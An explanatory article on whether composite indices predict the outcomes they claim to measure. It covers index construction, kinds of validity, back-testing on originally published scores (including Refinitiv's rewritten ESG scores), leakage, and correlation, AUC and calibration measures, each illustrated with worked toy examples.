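# Do composite indices predict the outcomes they claim to measure?

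## What a composite index is and what it means for one to predict

A composite index combines several measurements, called indicators, into one score for each country, city or company. The publisher usually sorts the scores into a ranking. For example, the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that counted more than 160 composite indices.

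Institutions use composite indices to decide which countries may borrow from international loan programmes and to inform broad policy debates, according to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of six indices and league tables. Investors also consult rankings of business climates and of companies' environmental and social conduct.

Much of this use rests on an expectation about the future. A donor who directs money to the states ranked most fragile expects conflict there. A health minister who wants to raise the country's preparedness ranking expects a better rank to mean fewer deaths in the next epidemic. Statisticians can check these expectations against outcomes, which are later events measured separately from the index. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores fixed at one date agree with outcomes measured afterwards.

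### Building a small index

Suppose a health agency wants to rank three invented countries, Arvia, Belmora and Cestria, by their readiness for an epidemic. It first chooses two indicators: the number of doctors per 10,000 people, and the percentage of districts with a laboratory that can test for infectious diseases.

The agency cannot add doctors to percentages, so it next puts both indicators on one scale. A common method, min-max normalisation, subtracts the lowest value in the group from each country's value and divides the result by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Belmora has 34 doctors per 10,000 people, in a group that runs from 10 to 50, so it scores (34 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.6. The agency then gives each indicator a weight, adds the weighted scores and ranks the countries by their totals.

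| Country | Doctors per 10,000 | Districts with a laboratory | Doctors, rescaled | Laboratories, rescaled | Score with weights 70/30 | Score with weights 50/50 | Score with weights 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 50 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Belmora | 34 | 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cestria | 10 | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If doctors carry 70 per cent of the weight, Arvia ranks first and Cestria last, and the order reverses if laboratories carry 70 per cent instead. With equal weights, Belmora ranks first and the other two tie. Only the weights differ between these rankings. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) poses the mathematical problem of finding the weights that rank a chosen country as high as possible, and uses the OECD's Better Life Index as its case.

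The other steps can reorder countries too. Suppose a fourth country joins the group, with 90 doctors per 10,000 people and laboratories in 60 per cent of its districts. The scale for doctors now runs from 10 to 90. With weights of 70/30, Arvia's score falls to 0.35 and Belmora's to 0.39, so Belmora overtakes Arvia although their own figures have not changed. The order also changes if the agency multiplies the rescaled values, as a geometric mean does, instead of adding them. Any zero then makes the whole score zero, so Arvia and Cestria both drop to the bottom.

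An example this small exaggerates the problem. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods on a fictitious set of ten countries. Most methods gave similar rankings. They differed mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles, like Arvia and Cestria here, and when the method derived the weights from the data.

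### The standard steps

The handbook remains a common starting point for builders of indices. It sets out ten steps:

1. Define the phenomenon and its parts in a theoretical framework.
2. Select indicators for their relevance, soundness and coverage.
3. Estimate missing values, and record how reliable the estimates are.
4. Examine how the indicators relate to one another statistically.
5. Normalise the indicators so that they share a scale.
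6. Weight and combine them in line with the framework.
7. Vary the earlier choices and see how far scores and ranks move.
8. Go back to the data to find which indicators drive each country's result.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results clearly.

The OECD handbook calls the weights in an index "essentially value judgements", whatever method is used to set them. Most indices weight every indicator equally, and the handbook warns that this can hide the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the choice. It mainly recommends that builders be open about how they made each decision. It says an index is justified by its fitness for its intended purpose and its acceptance by peers, which is a looser standard than success in forecasting.

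Some expert bodies prefer to stop before the sixth step. In 2026, the United Nations expert group on measuring progress beyond gross domestic product presented a dashboard of separate indicators and proposed no composite index. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues attribute that choice to the difficulty of combining unlike things without arbitrary weights. The OECD still follows the handbook's steps to build and publish its own composites, but it concedes that users often misinterpret such scores because they cannot see what went into them.

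### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists faced the same problem earlier with tests of intelligence and personality, and their terms also apply to indices. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes four kinds of validity.

A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the field that interests the tester. The tester establishes this mostly by reasoning, first defining the field and then sampling from it systematically. The toy index would do badly because its two indicators cover very little of readiness for an epidemic, which presumably also involves vaccine stocks, hospital space and public trust.

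Concurrent validity is agreement with an outside measure taken at about the same time. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test would check that each pupil scores similarly on both.

Predictive validity is assessed by comparing test scores with an outside measure taken later. Most students who scored high on engineering interests in one vocational questionnaire were working as engineers 19 years later. The tester may not care about the tested skill itself. An employer, for example, may ask applicants to arrange wooden blocks only because their scores predict good work.

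Construct validity is the degree to which a score behaves as the concept it is named after should behave. Researchers turn to it when no single outside measure can stand for the concept. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of proneness to anxiety whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense they are. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims. None of these results is enough alone, but together they make it reasonable to say that the test measures anxiety.

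Predictive validity can therefore support construct validity, but one can exist without the other. National income might forecast deaths in an epidemic fairly well, but income is not the same thing as readiness.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, it has three possible explanations: the test does not measure the concept, the theory linking the concept to the outcome is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the link. If the toy index failed to forecast deaths, its two indicators might not measure readiness. The index might measure readiness well, but readiness might save few lives. Or the countries might have counted deaths so badly that the comparison was worthless.

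Cronbach and Meehl limit this latitude. They place the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it for practical decisions, and they treat negative evidence from a proper study as a reason to stop until somebody reconciles the test with the concept. They also hold that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An index may support one inference and fail to support another, so calling it "valid" overall is not very informative.

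### Indices that reflect a trait and indices that define one

The conclusion to draw from a failed prediction also depends on how the indicators relate to the concept. In a reflective model, a hidden trait causes the indicators, much as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer used to measure it. Each indicator xⱼ equals λⱼη + εⱼ, where η is the trait, λⱼ is how strongly the indicator responds to it and εⱼ is error. The indicators are more or less interchangeable, so dropping one doesn't change the concept.

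In a formative model, by contrast, the indicators make up the concept, so that η = Σγⱼxⱼ + ζ, where γⱼ is the contribution of each indicator and ζ covers whatever the indicators leave out. Dropping an indicator therefore changes what the score is about. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, distinguish a further case, where the score is a weighted sum with no error term, C = Σwⱼxⱼ. This sum is a convenience and need not correspond to any single thing in the world.

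One way to tell the models apart is to imagine the trait changing and ask whether every indicator would change with it. Bollen and Bauldry apply this test to five survey questions about health that 483 American adults answered in 1991. People who feel healthier should both rate their health higher and be more satisfied with it, and the two answers correlate at 0.56. A hospital stay may cause people to feel unwell but does not result from that feeling. Stays in the past year correlated at −0.23 with stays in the four years before, which would be strange if both reflected one trait. A model that treated all five answers as reflections of the trait fitted the data badly, while one that treated three of them as causes fitted well.

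The toy index is formative by the same thought experiment, because Arvia's doctors are part of what would make it ready for an epidemic, not a result of its readiness. *Rank-optimal weighting* also classifies indices of human development, prosperity and social progress as formative. But usage is not settled. *Ratings and rankings* describes composite indices as attempts to capture dimensions of reality that are "possibly latent", meaning hidden, and the handbook leaves the question to future editions.

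The distinction affects which evidence counts. The handbook's tools include Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises as indicators become more correlated. A high alpha is reassuring if the indicators reflect one trait, but it is not a merit in itself in a formative index, because doctors and laboratories can both matter without being correlated.

This distinction also changes what a failed prediction means. If readiness is a hidden trait that affects the indicators and also lowers deaths, repeated failure to predict deaths suggests that the indicators measure the trait poorly or that the theory about deaths is wrong. With better indicators, readiness might still turn out to predict deaths. If the index is only a weighted sum of its indicators, Belmora's score of 0.60 follows from arithmetic, and the outcome of an epidemic can't refute it. For this reason, Bollen and Bauldry write that the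 question of validity "seems out of place" for a pure composite.

Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) disagree, at least about formative constructs in general. They contend that nobody can justify treating a construct as formative without considering the outcomes it relates to. Their position is more useful for published rankings. An agency can add up any numbers it likes, but it makes a further claim when it calls the total "readiness" and advises governments to raise it. If the total fails to predict outcomes, the sum is still correct, but the name, the components and the advice are in doubt. The weights are also in doubt, since the weights that best predict one outcome may not suit another.

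### Description, capacity and forecast

Publishers and readers attach three different claims to a ranking, often without separating them.

A description is a claim about the present, such as that Arvia has more doctors per head than Belmora. Anyone can check it against the underlying data, and later events don't affect whether it is true.

A statement of capacity describes what a country could do if the need arose. Cronbach and Meehl define constructs in a similar conditional way, saying that people with a certain attribute will, in a certain situation, act in a certain way with some stated probability. Only an epidemic tests a country's readiness for one, and a government may then fail to use good laboratories. Defenders of a capacity ranking, such as the Global Health Security Index of countries' preparedness for epidemics, can therefore respond to a bad result by arguing that the capacity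 existed but went unused. This argument is reasonable for a single country, but it is weaker if high scorers as a group do no better than low scorers when the need arises.

A forecast is an unconditional claim about what will happen, such as that Arvia will lose fewer people than Cestria. Whether it comes true depends on capacity, but also on how governments act, how old the populations are and whether the disease arrives at all. Of the three claims, it is the easiest to prove wrong and the most useful to anyone with money or lives at stake.

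The handbook's teaching example includes all three. The Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001, combines eight indicators, including patents, internet use, electricity, telephones and years of schooling. As a description, it ranks countries by their technology achievements at the time, with Finland first. The handbook also says that the index covers four dimensions of "technological capacity". It adds that higher technology achievement "should lead to higher wealth", which is a claim about consequences.

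The OECD handbook illustrates that last claim by plotting the index against national income per person in 2000. Among OECD countries the squared correlation is 0.47, so a straight line through the points accounts for just under half of the variation in income. Norway falls well off the line because of its oil revenues. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms this is concurrent evidence, since the index and the income figures describe the same period. The handbook acknowledges that this evidence cannot show whether technology makes countries rich or rich countries buy technology. Testing the forecast would require comparing the 2001 scores with income growth in later years.

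The plot belongs to the ninth step, on links to other measures, where the handbook comes closest to recommending a test against outcomes. It recommends using these links to check an index's explanatory power. For instance, a higher score on an index of the environment for business start-ups should go with a higher rate of new firms entering the market. The handbook advises builders to first remove any component that the index shares with the outside measure, such as national income in an index of sustainable development, because otherwise they partly correlate a number with itself. It also suggests recalculating the index 10,000 times with random weights and reporting the highest, median and lowest correlation, to show whether the link depends on one convenient choice of weights.

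The step does not require the outside measure to come later than the scores. The handbook does mention Granger tests, which examine whether past values of one series help to forecast another, but notes that the necessary time series are often missing. An index can therefore complete all ten steps without anyone comparing it with a later event. The handbook excludes composite leading indicators, which economists build to anticipate turns in the business cycle, because these indicators rely on different statistical methods.

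## How to back-test an index on scores that existed at the time

A back-test compares an index's past scores with the outcomes that followed. It can easily overstate by accident how well the index predicts, often because it uses information that nobody had when the scores came out. The result therefore depends on the vintage of the scores, meaning the version the publisher released at a given date, before any later revision.

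### The procedure

Suppose the health agency published its ranking of Arvia, Belmora and Cestria in January 2019, with equal weights. An epidemic began in 2020, and a researcher now wants to know whether the ranking predicted the deaths. The test has six steps.

1. State the claim so that it could turn out false. No death count could contradict the statement "the index captures readiness". It could contradict "countries with higher scores in January 2019 will lose fewer people per million in the next epidemic". Without such a sentence, the researcher can read almost any result as a success.

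2. Name the outcome and the time window in advance. The researcher could count recorded deaths or excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from earlier years), and could stop after one year or three. Someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that fits. Even if an index is unrelated to every outcome, 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 64 per cent chance of at least one apparent success, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

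3. Take the scores as first published. Publishers correct data, change methods and replace old files, so today's file may contain scores that the agency calculated after the epidemic.

4. Remove components that contain the outcome. Otherwise there is leakage: information about the outcome enters the score and makes it look more predictive than it was. A fragility index that counts current conflict among its indicators, for instance, will agree with next year's conflict partly because wars last for years.

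5. Look forward from the date of publication. The year in an index's title is not a safe guide, since a "2020" index that came out in December 2020 may already reflect the epidemic. The researcher can wait for new events or use past events that played no part in building the index. A test that skips this step shows only that the index agrees with the present.

6. Compare the scores with the outcomes and report the result, good or bad. A common measure is the rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two orderings agree. If researchers publish only their successes, indices will look better than they are.

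Skipping the third step can make a failed forecast look perfect. Suppose Cestria lost the fewest people and Arvia the most. The original 2019 ranking put Belmora first and tied the other two, so it did not predict this order. In 2021 the agency gives laboratories 70 per cent of the weight and recalculates the 2019 scores to match. The 2019 ranking is now Cestria, Belmora, Arvia, which matches the order of deaths from fewest to most. A student who downloads the file in 2022 will find the revised ranking and could mistake it for a forecast made in 2019.

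### Refinitiv's rewritten scores

Something similar happened to a database that many investors use. ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Refinitiv, a data company that now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), sells scores from 0 to 100 that rank each company against its peers. More than 1,500 academic articles mention the database, according to Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*

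Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 on 25 September 2018. They downloaded the scores for the same companies and years again on 29 September 2020. The two files had 29,828 firm-years in common, where a firm-year is one company's score for one year. *Rewriting History II*, an earlier version of their study, reported that no overall score was the same in both files. Refinitiv had lowered 87 per cent of them and raised 13 per cent. The median score fell by 18 per cent.

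| | File from September 2018 | File from September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score | 50 | 42 |
| Average environmental score | 50 | 33 |
| Average social score | 50 | 42 |
| Average governance score | 50 | 48 |
| Extra yearly return per point of environmental and social score | 0.001 percentage points | 0.031 percentage points |
| t-statistic of that link | 0.06 | 2.43 |

Scores changed by different amounts, so companies also changed places in the ranking. When the researchers sorted the companies into ten equal groups by score, 59 per cent of firm-years were in a different group in the second file, and 16 per cent moved by two groups or more. In the top group, 70 per cent of firm-years were the same in both files, or 57 per cent when the researchers used a score that averages the environmental and social parts. Many investment strategies buy the top group and avoid the bottom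 one, so the two files would have produced quite different portfolios.

The main cause was a new scoring method, which Refinitiv introduced in April 2020 and applied to past years as well as new ones. A company that left a yes-or-no question unanswered now received zero for it instead of 0.5. Refinitiv also began to weight questions differently for each industry. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024), which covers 6,149 companies, reports a similar share of downgrades. It adds that the new weights do not explain them, which leaves the zero for missing answers as the likely reason.

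Berg and colleagues then ran the same back-test on both files. They compared each company's environmental and social score for one fiscal year with its stock return over the twelve months from the following July, and controlled for size, debt, profits, country, industry and year. They found no link in the 2018 file. In the 2020 file the link was positive, with a t-statistic above 2, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance. Shares in companies with a rewritten score one standard deviation higher returned 0.94 percentage points more a year. Investors could not have earned this extra return by following the rewritten scores, because those scores did not exist when they would have had to buy the shares.

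The earlier version of the study found a similar result for the stock-market crash of early 2020. Among companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, those with high environmental and social scores performed better than others after 24 February 2020, but only when Berg and colleagues used the scores from the rewritten file.

The researchers suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for ESG ratings and like ratings that seem to predict returns, and Refinitiv's rewriting tended to raise companies' environmental and social scores for years in which their shares did well. Refinitiv rejected the criticism. In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a spokesperson called the charge of secrecy "patently false" and said the company had announced the new method and discussed it with clients from 2019.

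That reply covers the change of April 2020, which the study also describes as public, but not the smaller changes that followed. Berg and colleagues downloaded the old scores twice more in early 2021, six weeks apart and with no new method in between. Between the two downloads, 86 per cent of the scores had changed, mostly by a little, while the underlying data had changed for only 6 per cent of firm-years. The researchers consider this consistent with a commercial motive, because outsiders cannot easily check how a rating company combines its data. Liang (2021), in *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”*, suggests a more innocent explanation. The scores are percentile ranks, so each company that joins the database can shift the scores of its peers.

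The motive remains uncertain. Successful companies may answer more questions, in which case the new penalty for missing answers would have favoured them unintentionally. The researchers could not check this because the 2018 and 2020 files did not include the individual answers. The motive makes no difference to a back-test, because the 2020 file misrepresents what an investor knew in 2014 either way.

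Even in the 2018 file, the study's "initial" scores for 2012 are partly a reconstruction, because Refinitiv's former owner introduced this version of the overall score in 2017 and filled in the earlier years afterwards. A clean test needs copies saved each year, which Refinitiv began to sell as a separate subscription in January 2021. Stock returns also cannot show whether highly rated companies later behave better.

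### Why a recalculated history is not an out-of-sample test

An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that had no influence on how the index was built. Scores recalculated with a new method can fail to meet this condition even if they contain no new data, because the people who designed the method may already have known the outcomes.

After COVID-19, for example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and its fellow publishers added 31 questions to the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, on subjects including supply chains, laboratories and government effectiveness. They then recalculated every country's 2019 score with the new questions, using only information that was public through 2019, according to the GHS Index website. This was a sensible way to let readers compare 2019 with 2021. But NTI had revised the framework to reflect "new lessons", according to its *2021 GHS Index Methodology* (2021),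 so if the recalculated scores fit COVID-19 deaths better than the original ones do, hindsight could be the reason. The data files on the GHS Index website hold scores for both years, so anyone testing the index against the pandemic has to check which version of the 2019 scores they have.

Hindsight can greatly change the result of a back-test. According to the OECD handbook, a builder can maximise or minimise an index's correlation with an outside measure through the choice of weights. In *The Smart Beta Mirage*, Huang, Song and Xiang (2023) measured how well such a fit holds up on new outcomes. They studied American "smart beta" funds, which follow stock indices that select or weight shares by a formula. Fund companies advertise these formulas with the returns they would have earned before launch. After adjustment for market risk, the indices beat the market on paper by 2.77 per cent a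 year over an average of 13 years before the funds went on sale, then trailed it by 0.44 per cent a year over an average of six years afterwards.

The researchers found that other explanations, such as a general decline in returns to these investing styles, did not account for the drop. The drop was larger where designers had more freedom, for example in formulas that combined several factors or that the fund company had built itself, and smaller for indices derived from well-known existing ones. This suggests that designers had picked formulas to fit the past. Country indices differ from stock portfolios, but their builders also choose indicators and weights knowing past outcomes.

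Researchers can still test a new method fairly on outcomes that follow its release. Liang made this point about Refinitiv, where the test is whether the 2020 ratings predict returns from 2021 onward. A-Team Insight's *LSEG Rebuilds ESG Scoring From Scratch* reports that LSEG has since launched another scoring method and calculated its scores only back to fiscal year 2022. LSEG says earlier data are too thin on newer themes such as biodiversity. Investors who want a longer back-test will have to use the old scores, which LSEG plans to keep running until at least the end of 2027.

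An index can still predict outcomes in a test that uses only the figures available at the time. Economists have long argued over whether the leading index of the American economy, a composite of ten indicators, passes such a test. Diebold and Rudebusch found in an early test that it did not, but *Macroeconomic forecasting with real-time data* later found that the index can forecast the growth of industrial production in real time.

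### Leakage through shared inputs

An index can leak even if nobody revises it, because the score and the outcome may draw on the same data. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) dealt with this problem in *AgentPulse*, which ranks 50 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Their composite is 35 per cent benchmark results, 25 per cent adoption, 20 per cent the tone of online discussion and 20 per cent how well developers maintain the software. They wanted to test it against popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like. But the adoption factor already counted those stars, and the maintenance factor used other GitHub data.

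The researchers therefore dropped both factors. Across the 35 agents with public code, the other two factors had a rank correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars and 0.49 with the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A little overlap remained because the discussion factor includes posts from both sites, but these made up under 6 per cent of the texts.

With the overlap removed, the test covers factors that carry only 55 per cent of the weight in the published ranking, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not validate the full composite. They suggest testing the full composite against something outside all its inputs, such as a survey of developers. The scores and the stars come from the same period, so the result is evidence of concurrent validity, although they describe it as prediction.

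### A sealed forward test

The MinervaScore grades stock-trading strategies from 0 to 100, using five statistical checks on whether a strategy's past profits reflect a real advantage or luck. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, tested the score for Minerva, the company that runs it. They simulated 2,000 strategies, so that they knew which ones had a real advantage. The score ranked a genuine strategy above a lucky one 98.9 per cent of the time.

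They then used real share prices. They selected 352 strategies on data from April 2016 to April 2018, and fixed the scores, the exclusions and the criterion for success before opening the data for the next two years, on which nobody at the company had run an experiment. The rank correlation between the scores and later risk-adjusted returns was 0.013 (p = 0.40), which is practically zero. The test was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15.

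Santoni and colleagues suggest that there was little for the score to detect, because only 45 per cent of the strategies made a positive return in the later period. That is plausible, but they accept that the score has not been shown to forecast in real markets. One of the two families of strategies had a correlation of 0.134, with a p-value below 0.05, but they drew no conclusion from it because they would have been choosing the favourable half after seeing the results. They later corrected one of the five checks and re-scored 340 of the strategies, which gave a correlation of 0.011. They labelled this analysis exploratory because they already knew the outcomes.

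## How to measure agreement between a ranking and later outcomes

The last step of a back-test is to compare scores with outcomes, and researchers usually report the result as a single number. They can choose from several measures, and the same index may do well on one and poorly on another. A government that wants to know whether the whole ranking was in the right order needs a different measure from a donor who can help only the three countries in most danger.

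### Eight countries and an epidemic

Suppose an index scores eight countries, A to H, on readiness for an epidemic. An epidemic follows, and a researcher counts the deaths.

| Country | Index score | Index rank | Deaths per million | Outcome rank | Difference in rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 200 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 500 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
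| D | 50 | 4 | 300 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 400 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 30 | 6 | 800 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| G | 20 | 7 | 600 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 10 | 8 | 700 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Rank 1 means the highest score in one column and the fewest deaths in the other, so a perfect forecast would make the two columns of ranks identical.

**Pearson's r** measures how close the points on a scatter plot lie to a straight line:

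r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x is the score, y is the death rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 45 and 450. Country A is 35 points above the average score and 250 deaths below the average death rate, so it contributes 35 × −250 = −8,750 to the numerator. The eight contributions add up to −35,000. The denominator is √(4,200 × 420,000) = 42,000, so r = −0.83. r is negative because higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index implied.

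One extreme country can dominate r, because the formula uses the actual amounts. If F had lost 4,000 people per million instead of 800, r would shrink to −0.38, even though no country would change place in either ranking. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) simulated 200 points with an r of 0.231 and added one more. Depending on where they put it, r fell as low as 0.100 or rose as high as 0.312.

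**Spearman's rho**, the most common rank correlation, is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is each country's difference in rank and n is the number of countries. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (8 × 63) = 0.83. Squaring makes large misplacements count for more: C and F are each only two places out, but they account for 8 of the 14. In the simulation by de Winter and colleagues, the extra point could move rho only between 0.204 and 0.233.

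**Kendall's tau** compares countries two at a time. Eight countries make 28 pairs. The index put 23 of them in the right order and five in the wrong order (A and B, C and D, C and E, F and G, F and H). Tau is the difference between the two counts, divided by the total:

τ = (23 − 5) / 28 = 0.64

Tau is the easiest of the three to explain. If there are no ties, (τ + 1) / 2 is the share of pairs in the right order, which is 82 per cent here. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data, so a tau of 0.64 is not a worse result than a rho of 0.83. For example, when two variables follow a normal distribution and r is 0.50, rho is 0.48 and tau is 0.33.

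The choice between r and the rank measures depends partly on the data. De Winter and colleagues found that r varies slightly less than rho from sample to sample when the data are normal, but considerably more when a few values are very large. Data on deaths, conflict and investment usually include a few very large values, so a rank correlation is the safer default. However, it ignores the size of the differences between countries. Rho is 0.83 whether F loses 800 people per million or 4,000, although the second outcome is much worse. *On Correlation Coefficients* (2024) sensibly recommends studying the scatter plot before choosing any coefficient, which is quick to do with eight countries.

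### Catching the worst outcomes

A donor with money for three countries doesn't need to know whether A is better prepared than B. The relevant measure is the share of bad outcomes caught among the worst-ranked k countries:

share caught = bad outcomes among the worst-ranked k / all bad outcomes

Medical researchers call this share sensitivity or recall. If a bad outcome means 600 or more deaths per million, then F, G and H had bad outcomes. They are also the index's bottom three, so with k = 3 the share is 100 per cent. A random choice of three countries would include 37.5 per cent of them on average, and all three only 1 time in 56. If the donor had money for only two countries, it would have helped G and H and missed F, which suffered most.

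The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, removes the need to fix k. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". To draw the curve, a researcher flags countries one by one from the bottom of the ranking upwards. After each step, the researcher plots the share of bad outcomes caught against the share of other countries flagged by mistake. The area under the curve equals the chance that the index ranks a randomly chosen country with a bad outcome below a randomly chosen country without one:

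AUC = correctly ordered bad–good pairs / (number of bad × number of good)

A tie counts as half a correct pair. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs, all in the right order, so the AUC is 1.00. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, warn that no AUC, however high, is enough by itself to show that a model is useful, because it doesn't account for how serious different mistakes are.

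Two other outcomes for the same eight countries show what each measure can hide.

| Outcome ranks of A to H | Rho | Tau | AUC for the three worst outcomes | Worst outcomes caught in the bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, 8, 6, 7 (the example) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 2 of 3 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

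In the middle row, rho is unchanged and tau is higher, but the worst outcome happened in E, which the index had ranked in the middle, so a donor relying on the ranking would have missed it. In the bottom row, the index perfectly separates the three countries with the worst outcomes from the five safer ones, but it is otherwise almost useless because it ranks those five in exactly the reverse order. Its publisher could still truthfully advertise that it had identified every disaster.

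### Why a rank cannot be calibrated

These correlations and areas under the curve would stay the same if every forecast were ten times too low, so they do not measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated risks and what happens. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain that if a model gives a group of people a 10 per cent risk of a disease, about 10 in every 100 of them should have or develop it.

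A rank alone does not give a probability, so it cannot be compared with the observed frequency of the outcome. Every edition of an index has a country in last place, whether the outcome was rare or common that year. Scores have the same limitation, because a score of 10 out of 100 does not mean a 10 per cent chance of the outcome.

Checking a ranking's calibration therefore requires converting it into probabilities first. Suppose the agency says that F, G and H each have a 70 per cent chance of losing 600 or more people per million, and that the other five each have a 10 per cent chance. It then expects 3 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.6 bad outcomes, close to the three that occurred. A rival agency uses the same order but gives chances of 7 and 1 per cent, so it expects only 0.26. Both agencies have an AUC of 1.00, but a government that relied on the rival's probabilities would probably not have prepared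 for any bad outcomes.

The 2019 paper on calibration describes two British models that estimated the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a test on two million patients, their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20 per cent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. Researchers often don't report calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63 per cent of models came with a measure of discrimination, such as the AUC, and only 36 per cent with a measure of calibration.

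For a country index, a single epidemic also supplies too few cases to draw a precise calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that such a curve needs at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it, and the United Nations has only 193 members. With fewer cases, a tester can still check whether the average stated risk matches the overall frequency of the event, as in the example of the two agencies.

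### Few countries, and fewer than they seem

A rho of 0.83 from eight countries is a rough estimate. Fisher's transformation, with a common adjustment for ranks, gives an approximate 95 per cent interval. The transformed value is ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] = 1.20, and its standard error is √[(1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)] = 0.52. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a range from about 0.18 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be weak or nearly perfect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, since only about 1.5 per cent of random orderings of eight countries produce a rho at least this far from zero.

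De Winter and colleagues cite a simulation study which found that correlations become reasonably stable only as the sample approaches 250. No index of countries will have a sample that large, so a difference between a rho of 0.5 for one index and 0.6 for another often means little.

These calculations also assume that each country is a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring countries often have similar climates and institutions and experience the same wave of an epidemic. If the eight countries were really four pairs of near-identical neighbours, a perfect ranking would arise by luck once in 24 attempts, rather than the once in 40,320 expected for eight independent countries. Researchers can partly allow for this by checking whether the correlation holds within each region, or by shuffling whole regions instead of single countries when they work out what chance would produce.

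Restricting the sample to rich countries tends to lower the correlation, because their scores are often similar, which leaves less variation for the index to explain. Researchers often have a good reason for the restriction, such as better death records. If A to D are the rich countries in the example, rho is only 0.60 among them and 0.40 among E to H. The index itself hasn't changed, but most of the correlation in the full sample came from the difference between the two groups. Whether the index separates those groups better than national income would is a separate question.

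A standard formula shows how much a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation when the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. If r is the correlation in the full sample and u is the share of the original spread in scores that remains, the restricted correlation is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). With r = 0.60 and half the spread, it falls to 0.35. The AUC also depends on the sample. *Model-Based ROC Curve* and *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) both note that measures of discrimination depend on the mix of cases, so the same medical model can have a different AUC in a different group of patients. An index may therefore predict outcomes well across the whole world but fail to rank rich countries such as Denmark and Norway, so a result from one group does not prove or refute a claim about the other.

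### Choosing among outcomes, dates and measures

The AUC of 1.00 in the example depends on counting three outcomes as bad. As the number of outcomes counted as bad rises from one to seven, the AUC is 0.71, 0.92, 1.00, 0.88, 0.93, 1.00 and 0.86. A researcher who calculated all seven values and published only the highest would mislead readers, even though the published value would be correct.

Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, propose taking a weighted average of the AUCs at every cut-off instead of choosing one cut-off. Cut-offs near the middle get the most weight. In the example, the seven cut-offs involve 84 comparisons between a bad and a good outcome, of which 77 are correct, so the average is 0.917. They prove that without ties this average always equals (ρ + 1) / 2, where ρ is Spearman's rho. Spearman's rho therefore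 summarizes how well the ranking separates worse from better outcomes across all possible cut-offs. For rare events such as the outbreak of war, however, the cut-offs that matter are not near the middle.

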